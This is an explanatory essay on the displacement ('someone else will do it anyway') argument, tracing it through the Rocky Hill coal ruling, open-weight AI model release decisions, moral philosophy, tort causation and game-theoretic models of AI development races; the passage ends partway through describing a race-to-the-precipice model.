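# The "someone else will do it anyway" argument in approving risky technologies and AI systems

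## What the argument claims

The displacement argument is that a decision-maker should allow a harmful or risky activity because refusing it would only move the harm to another actor. In everyday speech it is "if we don't do it, someone else will", words the law firm Clayton Utz used as a heading when it explained an Australian coal ruling to its clients. Courts often call it the market substitution argument. A ruder name, the "Drug Dealers Defence", appears in the case note *Gloucester Resources case* above a list of Australian mining disputes that goes back to 2005. More recently, AI companies have begun to reason similarly about releasing their models.

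### A coal mine and an AI model

Gloucester Resources Limited wanted to dig an open-cut mine at Rocky Hill, in the Gloucester Valley of New South Wales, and extract about 21 million tonnes of coking coal over 16 years. A state planning commission refused permission in 2017, and the company appealed. Its climate expert, Dr Fisher, told the court that steelmakers had few substitutes for coking coal and that demand would grow as countries such as India industrialised. If Australian mines did not meet that demand, he said, "mines will be developed in countries such as India and Indonesia", and at least the same amount of greenhouse gas would reach the atmosphere. The NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) rejected this argument. It also refused the mine, mainly because of its planning, visual and social effects on the valley.

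In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight AI model. Anyone can download, copy and modify such a model's trained parameters (the weights), and the developer has no real way to intervene afterwards. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers tested how much gpt-oss could help somebody plan a biological or cyber attack. They compared its results with those of three open-weight models that were already available, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most of the biological tests, at least one of the three already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but posed "minimal marginal risk" over existing open models. They wrote that these findings contributed to the decision to release.

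Dr Fisher made a forecast about mines that nobody had yet dug, whereas OpenAI pointed to files that people could already download. "Someone else already has" is much easier to check than "someone else will". For the most capable closed models, the argument still depends on a forecast, and the question is usually how many months others will take to match them. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models trail the leading closed American ones by just over four months. That estimate is for general capability, and the gap for any particular dangerous skill could be shorter or longer.

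Governments and AI companies continue to face decisions about risky technologies. In December 2026, Australia's federal government approved the largest coal mine expansion in New South Wales, extending mining by 20 years, according to The Queenslander's *Green light for state's largest coal mine expansion* (2026). The week before, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described a debate inside both companies about whether to stop releasing their most advanced models to the public, and even whether to train new ones.

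### The factual, moral and institutional claims

The "someone else will do it anyway" argument combines three claims. The factual claim is that if one actor is refused approval, others will supply whatever that actor would have supplied. The moral claim is that supplying it is therefore permissible. The institutional claim is that a regulator, a court or a company's board should therefore approve it.

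People move from one of these claims to the next without noticing, but each step needs its own support. A drug dealer may be right that his customer would otherwise buy from someone else, and most people would still think the sale wrong. A city could even accept that this one sale does no harm and still keep its ban on dealing, because the ban applies to every dealer and may prevent sales that one dealer's restraint would not.

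Brian Preston, the Chief Judge who decided the Rocky Hill case, thought that India or Indonesia might follow Australia's lead and refuse new mines of their own. If so, how much replacement occurs depends partly on who refuses and how publicly they do it.

He also found what he called a logical flaw in the argument. An environmental impact that a court has found unacceptable "remains unacceptable regardless of where it is caused", he wrote, so the prospect of another mine causing it is no reason to approve this one. This objection is to the moral and institutional claims, and it ought to hold even if the other mine were certain to open. Yet in the same paragraph he twice described the alternative mine as hypothetical and uncertain, which is an objection to the factual claim. It is hard to tell how much of his conclusion would stand if it were proved that the other mine would open. A mining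 company could reply that its argument was about the world's total emissions, not their location. Approving its mine would make that total no higher, and a court that cares about the climate has to care about the total.

The institutional claim takes an unusual form in AI because most models, unlike mines, don't need a permit. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which are developers' own policies on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. It found that most risk management in the field remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law. So the company that makes the argument usually also decides whether to accept it. Gloucester Resources had to convince a judge who was hearing experts from the other side, while OpenAI published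 its reasoning but did not need anyone else's approval.

### Full, partial and worse replacement

The factual claim varies in strength. In the strongest version, another tonne of coal replaces every tonne refused, so refusing changes nothing. American lawyers call this perfect substitution. The US Bureau of Land Management assumed it when it approved leases to expand existing coal mines. In 2017 a federal appeals court found the assumption unsupported and contrary to basic economics.

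In a market, partial replacement is more likely. When one supplier drops out, the price rises a little, other suppliers produce somewhat more, and some customers buy less. Economists estimate how much of the lost supply other suppliers replace by using elasticities, which are the percentages by which supply or demand changes when the price changes by one percent.

Another version of the argument claims that the substitute would do more harm per unit than the thing refused, so refusing can do damage. Dr Fisher also argued this, saying that Australian mines work to some of the highest environmental standards in the world and that pushing production abroad could therefore raise emissions. Clayton Utz's commentary notes that Queensland courts had accepted a similar argument for thermal coal, the kind that power stations burn. According to Bloomberg's *Australia Backs Coal Mine Extension, Stoking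 Climate Backlash* (2025), miners still argue that Australian coal is cleaner than coal from rivals such as Indonesia. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

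Evidence against one strength can be evidence for another, and Rocky Hill is a good illustration. Two experts who disagreed about future coal demand did agree that other Australian mines, existing or already approved, could meet it. The judge relied on this to dismiss the fear of dirtier foreign coal: any replacement would come from mines held to the same Australian standards. But if other Australian mines would fill the gap, the company is close to having shown full replacement by equals. The finding sinks its boldest claim and props up a more modest one. (Only props up, because mines that could meet the demand would not necessarily dig more coal in response to a refusal.)

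### The arithmetic

The displacement rate is the share of a refused activity that others would supply instead, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it). With that, the whole factual claim fits in one line:

**net harm of approving one unit = harm of that unit − (displacement rate × harm of the substitute unit)**

Suppose the displacement rate is 0.9 and the substitute is exactly as harmful as the original. Approving a unit that does 100 points of harm prevents 0.9 × 100 = 90 points elsewhere, so total harm rises by 10 points, or 10% of the unit's harm. If the substitute is 15% more harmful than the original, approval prevents 0.9 × 115 = 103.5 points, so total harm falls by 3.5 points, or 3.5% of the unit's harm. The table gives the net change for other values, as a percentage of the approved unit's harm.

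| Displacement rate | Substitute 15% cleaner | Equal harm | Substitute 15% dirtier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +100% | +100% | +100% |
| 0.5 | +57.5% | +50% | +42.5% |
| 0.8 | +32% | +20% | +8% |
| 0.9 | +23.5% | +10% | −3.5% |
| 1 | +15% | 0% | −15% |

Rounding a displacement rate of 0.9 up to 1 would leave out 2.1 million tonnes of extra coal for a mine the size of Rocky Hill. Even at a rate of 1, approval increases harm if the substitute would have been cleaner. An advocate who argues that the substitute would be worse has to establish both the displacement rate and how much worse the substitute is, fairly precisely. If the substitute is 15% dirtier, approval reduces harm only when the displacement rate is above roughly 0.87 (1 divided by 1.15). At a rate of 0.5, the substitute would have to be more than twice as harmful.

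The formula also assumes that harm in one place cancels harm in another. That is reasonable for greenhouse gases, since a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from. But noise and dust affect the people nearby, and a family in the Gloucester Valley is no better off if a mine there spares a family in Indonesia. The court refused the project mainly because of the harm to the valley itself. The formula leaves out benefits such as jobs, royalties or useful software, which a decision-maker has to weigh separately.

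### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the baseline

Most of the harm from AI is potential, so the discussion turns to risk. Absolute risk is the total risk that a system or project poses, whatever others do. Marginal risk is the risk it adds to a stated baseline, the situation it is compared with. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that marginal risk is generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on context and leave little data for estimating their probability. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, make a similar case for comparing a new AI system with the process it would replace, since the true outcomes of either may be slow, costly or impossible to learn. Such comparisons need not be excuses, and planners in New South Wales also compare a mine's costs and benefits with a base case in which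 the mine does not go ahead.

How much risk a system appears to add depends on the baseline. The baseline can be a person without AI tools, working alone or with an internet search engine. It can also be the technology of a fixed past year, as when Anthropic defines one of its danger thresholds by reference to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A developer can also compare a system with its own previous model or a competitor's current one. In tests with the non-profit SecureBio, versions of gpt-oss that OpenAI had deliberately trained for biological risk scored about the same as o3, an earlier closed OpenAI model, and some 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528. The difference would presumably be larger if the baseline were a novice with only a search engine.

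A moving baseline creates another problem. Suppose each new model is 5% riskier than the riskiest one already on the market, and every developer considers 5% tolerable. After ten releases, the risk is 63% higher than at the start, though nobody has approved an increase of more than 5%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns about this pattern, in which each model seems incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. It also reviews developers' policies and finds them inconsistent about which type of baseline they use. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible, but most evaluations still don't make that comparison systematically.

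Marginal risk comes closest to the displacement argument when the baseline is a competitor's model. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, the safety frameworks of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to this baseline, explicitly or implicitly. They consider the practice unusual. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they use the comparison to set a minimum standard, requiring a new system to be no more dangerous than the current state of the art. An airline probably could not win permission to cut its safety measures because a rival had a worse safety record.

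Part of the oddity comes from confusing "others do it too" with "others would do it instead". The forum post *marginal risk is bs* describes a hypothetical virus laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. If ten such laboratories already exist and their accidents are independent, together they carry a monthly risk of about 9.6%. An eleventh raises the risk to about 10.5%, adding 0.9 of a percentage point, nearly as much as it would add if it were the only one in the world. The other ten don't justify the eleventh, because it doesn't replace any of them. Misuse of AI can work differently, since an attacker who already has one capable model may gain little from a second that is no better. AI accidents are more like the laboratory example. Williams and colleagues give the example of chatbots that harm their users' mental health, where the damage probably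 grows with the number of people exposed, whichever company's model they use.

A small marginal risk on top of a large absolute risk is very different from a small marginal risk on top of almost none. Someone who sees only the marginal figure cannot tell them apart, which is a reason to consider both figures. Anthropic commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if their contribution to the total looks small compared with that of other developers' models.

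Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the argument. Studies of coal and oil markets can estimate the displacement rate, and so, more roughly, can the record of what rivals did after a developer held a model back. Controlled trials, in which some people attempt a task with an AI model and others without it, measure how much one model adds to one baseline, but not the displacement rate. Court rulings and written rules show what proof a decision-maker demands and whether the argument counts in law, but a judge who accepts perfect substitution has not measured it. The remaining questions require theory. Game theorists can work out what follows when every competitor reasons this way. The moral claim is a question for philosophers, because even an exact displacement rate would not settle whether a person may cause a harm that was going to happen anyway.

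## Whether another person's readiness to do harm excuses doing it

Suppose the factual claim is true, so that the displacement rate is exactly 1, the substitute is just as harmful, and everybody knows it. Most people would still blame a drug dealer whose customer could have bought elsewhere. Philosophers have disagreed for half a century about whether that reaction is sound, and much of the disagreement goes back to a thought experiment about a chemist.

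### George and the keener rival

Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, described George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife's job supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will continue even if George refuses, and that the post would go to a contemporary of George's who has no scruples and would probably advance the research faster. This is the "worse substitute" form of the displacement argument, and the family's needs give George a further reason to accept.

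In a companion case, a traveller named Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. If Jim kills one of them, the captain will free the rest. If he declines, a soldier named Pedro will kill all twenty. Consequentialists hold that only results make an act right or wrong. Utilitarians, the best-known kind, judge an act by the total welfare it produces, so they would say that George should take the job and Jim should shoot. Williams thought this answer was wrong for George and probably right for Jim, though not obviously right.

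Williams objected to the utilitarian's reasoning. If only results count, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, and other people's plans end up determining their choices. Williams started from the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does". George's opposition to these weapons may be one of the commitments around which he has built his life. Demanding that he drop it whenever a rival's zeal changes the expected results treats him as a channel for everyone's projects, and Williams called that an attack on his integrity in the most literal sense. He did not base this objection on a general distinction between acting and failing to act, which he thought too unclear to settle hard cases.

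This gives George a reason to refuse, but it is a poor general answer to the displacement argument because it depends on what George happens to care about. His rival has no objection to chemical weapons, so integrity gives him no reason to turn the job down. George's reason also has little to do with the people the weapons might kill. Williams did ask how much it matters that Jim's captives are real and in front of him rather than hypothetical or elsewhere, and most of the people a mine or an AI model might harm are elsewhere.

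### Stolen beans and two bullets

If a weapons chemist can be excused because someone else would do the job, almost any wrong act can be excused the same way. Jonathan Glover, in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), pointed out that somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or to run a gas chamber. He distinguished this excuse from the similar one that one person's contribution is too small to matter.

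Glover illustrates small contributions to harm with a raid on a village. A hundred armed bandits find a hundred villagers at lunch, and each bandit steals one lunch. A week later the bandits have qualms, so each takes a single bean from every plate of a hundred beans. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, and the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", as quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013). But each bandit has still taken a hundred beans, the equivalent of one lunch, and the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before. Glover concluded that where harm comes in degrees, each contributor is responsible for a fraction of it, however small the effect on any one victim.

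That answers the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter, but not the claim that someone else would make it anyway. If one bandit stays at home and a reserve bandit goes in his place, the villagers lose just as many beans. In the chemist's case, Glover looked to side effects. A chemist who refuses may find useful research to do, whereas the other candidates probably don't choose their work for its usefulness. His refusal may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues who respect him, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and means to work slowly, he has to deceive people for years, and dishonesty is hard to confine to one part of a life. The simple formula for net harm leaves out all these consequences. Glover admitted that they don't always favour refusing. For an obscure scientist with a large family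 and no other prospects, they might favour the weapons job, and Glover accepted that. Refusing to be the one through whom evil enters the world seemed to him too possessive an attitude to one's own virtue, since other people are likely to suffer for it.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, agreed that replaceability matters, and gave a case in which ignoring it would lead to more deaths. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people elsewhere on your own. Plainly you should save the ten. Parfit concluded that an act benefits or harms people only if they end up better or worse off than they would have been had you acted differently.

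The same principle seems to imply that some murderers do nothing wrong. X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Philosophers call such a death overdetermined. Given Y's shot, X's shot leaves the victim no worse off, and vice versa. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. He added that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm somebody. The people responsible are the smallest group such that the victim would have escaped harm if they had all acted differently, which here includes X and Y but not bystanders.

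He also described a case with the opposite result. X has tricked a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save someone else's life, but only by an act that also kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. If X alone had acted differently, the man would have lived, so the group consists of X alone, and Y does what he ought to do.

The displacement argument fits neither pattern neatly. X and Y both fired, but a rival who is merely ready to act hasn't done anything yet. If George takes the job, the keener chemist works elsewhere, and it is hard to say that their acts together harm anyone. One could extend Parfit's principle to cover what people are prepared to do, since the post might have stayed empty had both chemists been unwilling. This seems fair, but it goes beyond his wording, which is about acts. His principle applies more directly to an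 industry in which many firms already supply something harmful and each cites the others as its excuse.

### The case for taking the job

MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives the fullest defence of working in a harmful industry because somebody else would otherwise fill the post. His example is a graduate named Sophie. If she works for a charity and saves ten lives a week, but the person it would otherwise have hired might have saved nine, she makes a difference of one life a week. If she takes a lucrative job and gives away most of her salary, almost all the good her donations do is extra, because hardly anyone else who might have had that job would have done the same. MacAskill guessed that a typical graduate could make 40 times as much difference this way. He assumed that her donations would pay for two workers at charities ten times as effective,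 and that half the good she would have done as a charity worker would have happened anyway (2 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40).

MacAskill then applied the same subtraction to harm. Suppose the best-paid job open to Sophie is with a petrochemical company. She makes climate change worse only if she causes more emissions than her replacement would have. He saw no reason to expect that, and thought she might cause less because she cares about the damage. Nobody would then be worse off, and the people her donations reach would be better off. Even the likely victims of climate change, if they were well informed, would ask her to take the job. He compared her with Jim, and contrasted her with a surgeon who kills one patient to give his organs to five others.

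In other jobs, who gets hurt depends on who takes the job. A trader who speculates on wheat will make different trades from her replacement's, so some poor people will suffer whom the replacement would have spared. MacAskill relied here on the fact that the trader foresees the harm but does not intend it. He argued that her choice can be good if she does less damage than her replacement would, or if her donations do far more good than her trades do harm. His example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, kept them deliberately less efficient than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

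On integrity, MacAskill granted Williams's verdict about George but thought that few graduates resemble George, since many have no deep commitment against oil or finance. A campaigner who hates oil companies because they harm the climate may have misread her own commitment if working for one would help her reduce that harm. Friedrich Engels detested the capitalist firm where he worked for years to support Karl Marx, yet few people would accuse him of lacking integrity.

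MacAskill ranked careers by how much reason an altruist has to prefer them. He did not try to settle which careers are permissible, and he refused to defend hit men, concentration camp guards, drug dealers or child traffickers. His defence also depends on Sophie giving her money away or doing the job less harmfully than someone else would. It offers much less support to a company that keeps its profits and supplies its product as energetically as its rivals, showing at best that the company made things no worse.

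Even that finding may be too generous. When Sophie works for the charity, she saves ten lives where her replacement would have saved nine, because a competent employer picks the better candidate. Competent oil companies do the same, so their second choice would presumably have produced a little less oil. Unless Sophie deliberately works below her ability, her taking the job adds that difference to the harm. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that MacAskill had co-founded, retreated from its earlier emphasis on replaceability. It advised readers to ask for details whenever somebody uses replaceability to argue that a job has little impact, and warned that a confident answer would need much closer analysis, like the analysis the charity had done for doctors.

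### Complicity and wrongful ends

People tend to feel wholly responsible for the good they do but only partly responsible for harm they share with colleagues. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog made this point against MacAskill. It quoted Allen, a Wall Street veteran, who thought everyone in mortgage securitisation (bundling home loans into bonds) would have to give away more than they had ever earned to undo the harm it did. MacAskill could reply that he was asking about one trader, not a whole industry. But it isn't obvious that someone who knowingly works as part of a group may count only the harm she adds.

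The philosopher Christopher Kutz held that people aren't excused for their part in a harm because others would have done it without them. On his account, people take part in a collective act when they intend to do their part in a joint project. They then share authorship of the result and can say "we did it", whether or not the project needed them. On this view, a weapons chemist couldn't disown the weapons by pointing out that the laboratory would have managed without him. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) sets out and criticises Kutz's account.

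Nefsky doubts that appealing to participation answers the worry that one person's act makes no difference. She tests the appeal on Parfit's example of a helpful act, in which ten thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart for ten thousand men suffering from thirst in the desert. Each pint gives each man about one more drop. If a doubter is told that she should pour because she would be doing her part, she will ask how pouring can count as doing her part if her pint is useless. If the answer is that pouring expresses solidarity, she can reply that she could express it just as well with a banner and keep the water.

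These objections are much weaker when the act is harmful and the substitute is another person. The laboratory needs a chemist, and whoever takes the post does work that goes into the weapons. The chemist just doesn't have to be George rather than his rival. George would be complicit as one of the makers, but that doesn't settle how much his complicity should weigh against his children's welfare or the chance that he would slow the research down.

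A sharper test is whether the work would have failed if the harm had never come about. A wheat trader who hurt nobody would still make her money, and a mine whose carbon dioxide vanished would still sell its coal, but a nerve agent that can't injure anyone is a failed product. George may want the salary only for his family, but to do the job properly he has to try to make weapons deadlier. Some moral views forbid acting for such an end. On those views the rival's willingness is irrelevant, because it changes what will happen but not what George would be trying to do. MacAskill's distinction between intended and unintended harm leaves room for this objection. The objection applies less to most of the projects that regulators consider, including coal mines and general-purpose AI models, where the harm is a by-product.

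### A one-in-twenty-five chance

Consequentialists also have a reply that doesn't rely on complicity or intention. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagined a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases don't affect his orders, but a shopper who doesn't know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance that it will be an exact multiple of 25. If it is, he would have ordered one fewer crate had she not bought a chicken. Her expected effect is therefore 1/25 × 25, or one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered chickens one at a time.

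Kagan claimed that every case of this kind works the same way, even when each contribution seems imperceptible. Imagine a victim wired to a machine with a thousand switches, each of which seems to add too little current for him to feel. He reports no pain when all the switches are off and agony when they are all on. His report has to change somewhere in between, so at least one switch makes a difference to how he feels, and everyone who flips a switch risks flipping that one.

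Julia Nefsky replied the same year that a change in the victim's answer need not reflect a change in his pain, because words with vague boundaries force a speaker to switch answers somewhere. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, restates her conclusion that some acts have no chance of making a difference, and adds that others have a chance so tiny that it hardly counts. She credits the second point to Mark Budolfson, whose case against Kagan's style of reasoning appeared in full as Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*. He worries that if shops and suppliers routinely hold spare stock and throw some away, one purchase may have an expected effect far below the average. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, judges that Nefsky found serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but did not show his conclusion to be false, and argues that the best theories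 of vagueness imply a threshold in every such case. Thresholds are therefore probably common, but philosophers can't work out from first principles whether a particular buyer has a fair chance of being at one, because that depends on supply chains.

Kagan also made a concession that matters more for the displacement argument. Suppose a reliable informant tells the shopper that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. Hers will be the 67th, and the butcher will order two crates whether or not she buys it. Side effects aside, Kagan wrote, a consequentialist then has no objection to her buying it. People who say "someone else will do it anyway" are claiming to know what others will do as surely as this shopper does, but usually they are guessing. If an arms dealer is 95% sure that a rival would fill an order for 1,000 rifles, filling it himself adds 50 rifles to the world in expectation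 (0.05 × 1,000).

In rare cases, it really is certain that others will do the harm whatever you do. Richard Yetter Chappell's *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that the fault is then theirs, and that a moral theory isn't defective for excusing you. He thinks a theory is defective only if people who successfully follow it can together cause the harm. That could happen among rivals who each go ahead only because the others would.

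### Fires, asbestos and stolen aircraft

Courts face the same argument when they decide who must pay for an injury. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, normally uses the but-for test, under which a defendant caused an injury if it would not have happened without his conduct. In the English case *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a casualty doctor negligently sent away a night watchman who had arsenic poisoning. His widow lost her claim because he would have died even with proper treatment.

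The but-for test would clear both of Parfit's gunmen. American judges faced the same problem in cases where two fires merged and destroyed a house that either would have destroyed alone. In *Anderson v Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), the Minnesota Supreme Court allowed a landowner to recover from the railway if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage, even though another fire might have caused the same damage.

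The best-known asbestos decision is *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, after several employers in turn negligently exposed them to asbestos dust. Doctors couldn't tell which employer's fibres had started the disease. Under the but-for test, each employer could blame the others and every worker would lose. The House of Lords held that it was enough to prove that an employer had materially increased the risk. Four years later, in *Barker v Corus*, the same court limited each employer's liability to a share of the damages. Within months, Parliament made each employer liable for the full damages in mesothelioma cases.

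Asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, gets worse as the dose increases, so judges can treat it rather like Glover's beans. In *Holtby v Brigham & Cowan* (2000), a judge had cut the award against one employer by 25% to allow for exposure elsewhere, and the Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award.

These cases answer the displacement argument less fully than they first seem to. In *Fairchild*, one employer may well have been decisive, but nobody could prove which. Every defendant had also exposed the workers or started a fire, whereas the displacement argument is about what other people would have done. *Kuwait Airways v Iraqi Airways* (2002) comes closer. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq handed captured airliners to its state airline, and the Kuwaiti owner sued. Lord Nicholls said that the likelihood of somebody else wrongfully taking the aircraft was no reason to reduce the liability of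 the airline that had taken them. That settles who owes compensation after a wrong, but it doesn't show that the owner would have been any better off if the airline had refused the aircraft.

### From one act to a rule

A regulator's position is very different from George's. Williams considered whether George's example might influence other people, but dismissed the idea because George had no public role and other chemists had probably already made up their minds. A licensing authority does have a public role, and the next applicant will cite its decisions. However, a regulator can make little use of the argument from integrity. An official who finds a project abhorrent can resign, but her personal commitments are hardly a ground for refusing a permit.

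The side effects Glover described are larger when the person is prominent. He remarked that a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell might matter enormously, while most scientists attract little notice. He gave less weight to the question "what if everyone did that?" The philosopher David Lyons had argued that a full description of the chemist's act must include the fact that somebody else would do it anyway, and that the question then has the same answer as a question about the single act. A regulator has a practical reason to ask it, because she applies one rule to every applicant.

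Suppose a regulator oversees ten mines, each of which does 100 points of harm a year. If she closes one, the other nine and some foreign mines replace 90% of its output, so she prevents only 10 points of harm. If she closes all ten and foreign mines replace half the output, she prevents 500. Adding up ten separate assessments, each of them correct, would have given a total of only 100. Parfit advised individuals to ask whether they belong to a group that could do better together, and whether they could persuade it to do so. The regulator doesn't have to persuade the mines in her own territory, though she would have to persuade foreign governments.

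On the consequentialist view that MacAskill and Kagan defend, an official should approve a project if refusing every project like it would prevent no harm and approving it brings some benefit. She should also set conditions that make the project less harmful than whatever would replace it, much as Schindler limited the harm his factories did by running them badly. If she is unsure how much of the harm would happen anyway, she should count the expected harm of approval rather than treat it as zero.

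Someone who takes complicity seriously would say that a state that licenses a mine and collects royalties from it is a participant, so it needs a better reason than a bystander would. A person who believes it is always wrong to act for wrongful ends would refuse to license a weapon meant for unlawful killing, even if other countries would sell it, but would have to weigh a mine's emissions like any other side effect.

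The judges in *Fairchild* were also choosing a rule for a class of defendants. They relaxed the but-for test because otherwise every negligent employer could have escaped liability by pointing to another. A regulator who accepts the displacement argument from one applicant has to accept it from the next one with equally good evidence, and may end up approving all the projects that the applicants cited to show that refusal was pointless.

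## What happens when every competitor uses the argument

AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to go ahead, so each can cite the others as proof that its own restraint would achieve nothing. Game theorists use models to show how this reasoning can be sound for each developer and still leave all of them worse off.

### Two developers, two stable outcomes

Suppose developers A and B are each deciding whether to train a more dangerous model. The risk of a catastrophe, which would hurt both equally, is 2% if both hold back, 10% if one proceeds and 12% if both do. Proceeding brings profit and prestige, and each developer would accept 3 extra percentage points of risk to get them. In the table, each developer's score is the risk written as a negative number, plus 3 if that developer proceeds.

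| | B holds back | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A −2, B −2 | A −10, B −7 |
| A proceeds | A −7, B −10 | A −9, B −9 |

If B holds back, A would add 8 points of risk for a benefit worth 3, so A should hold back too. If B proceeds, A would add only 2 points, so A should proceed too. B faces the same choice. There are therefore two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither developer can do better by changing only its own decision. Either both hold back, at −2 each, or both proceed, at −9 each.

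When both developers proceed, each can truthfully report that its model adds 2 points to a risk that would have been 10% anyway. Together, though, they have raised the risk by 10 points, from 2% to 12%. Their reports add up to only 4 points because each developer treats the other's model as part of the baseline.

The outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do. A should proceed only if it thinks B is more than 83% likely to do so, because the risk A expects to add falls from 8 points to 2 as its confidence rises, and drops below 3 at five-sixths. Believing that B will probably proceed isn't enough. But if A announces that B is bound to proceed, B learns that A is about to, and so may gain a good reason to proceed that it lacked before. Afterwards, each will take the other's model as proof that it was right. Fear of falling behind lowers the level of confidence needed. If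 a developer that holds back alone also loses customers and staff worth 5 points, it should proceed once it is about 45% confident that its rival will.

### Assurance game or prisoner's dilemma

This is an assurance game, in which each player wants to do whatever the other does. Journalists usually invoke the prisoner's dilemma instead, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by proceeding whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither proceeded. The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if proceeding is worth 9 points instead of 3. If B holds back, A then scores −1 by proceeding and −2 by holding back. If B proceeds, A scores −3 by proceeding and −10 by holding back. So both proceed and score −3 each, although they would have scored −2 each if both had held back.

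| Value of proceeding | What each developer should do |
|---|---|
| Under 2 points | Hold back, whatever the other does |
| 2 to 8 points | Copy the other |
| 8 to 10 points | Proceed, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint |
| Over 10 points | Proceed, and prefer that outcome to mutual restraint |

In the last row, the developers have no regrets, but the public might, because it bears the risk without sharing the profit. A prisoner's dilemma can also arise when a lead is valuable only to a developer who proceeds alone. If proceeding alone were worth 9 points and proceeding alongside a rival were still worth 3, both would proceed and end up at −9.

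The two games call for different policies. In an assurance game, a developer that can see its rival holding back has enough reason to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would gain by going ahead, so an agreement needs penalties, or a relationship long enough for each side to punish cheating later.

Public statements don't reveal which game the companies are playing. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. More than 1,200 had signed it, according to Fortune (2026). It described pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone and, according to The Decoder, complained that tools for coordinating don't yet exist. A player in either game could sincerely sign that. Better evidence would be whether a developer carries on when it knows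 its rivals have stopped and it faces no penalty for continuing. Figures on how much revenue, investment or military advantage a few months' lead brings would help too.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little evidence from volunteers. Participants based their choices on their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. That looks more like an assurance game than a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which the opponent's choice shouldn't matter. However, people also reward cooperation and retaliate when they play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and these volunteers had no company at stake.

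*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) as a prisoner's dilemma, then disputes the payoffs. It argues that this case exaggerates the benefits of winning and ignores how much one side's racing pushes the other to race. If so, racing may not benefit even the side that does it.

### The race to the precipice

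*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the danger changes with the number of competitors and what they know about one another. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

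A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means that ability matters much more than cutting corners.

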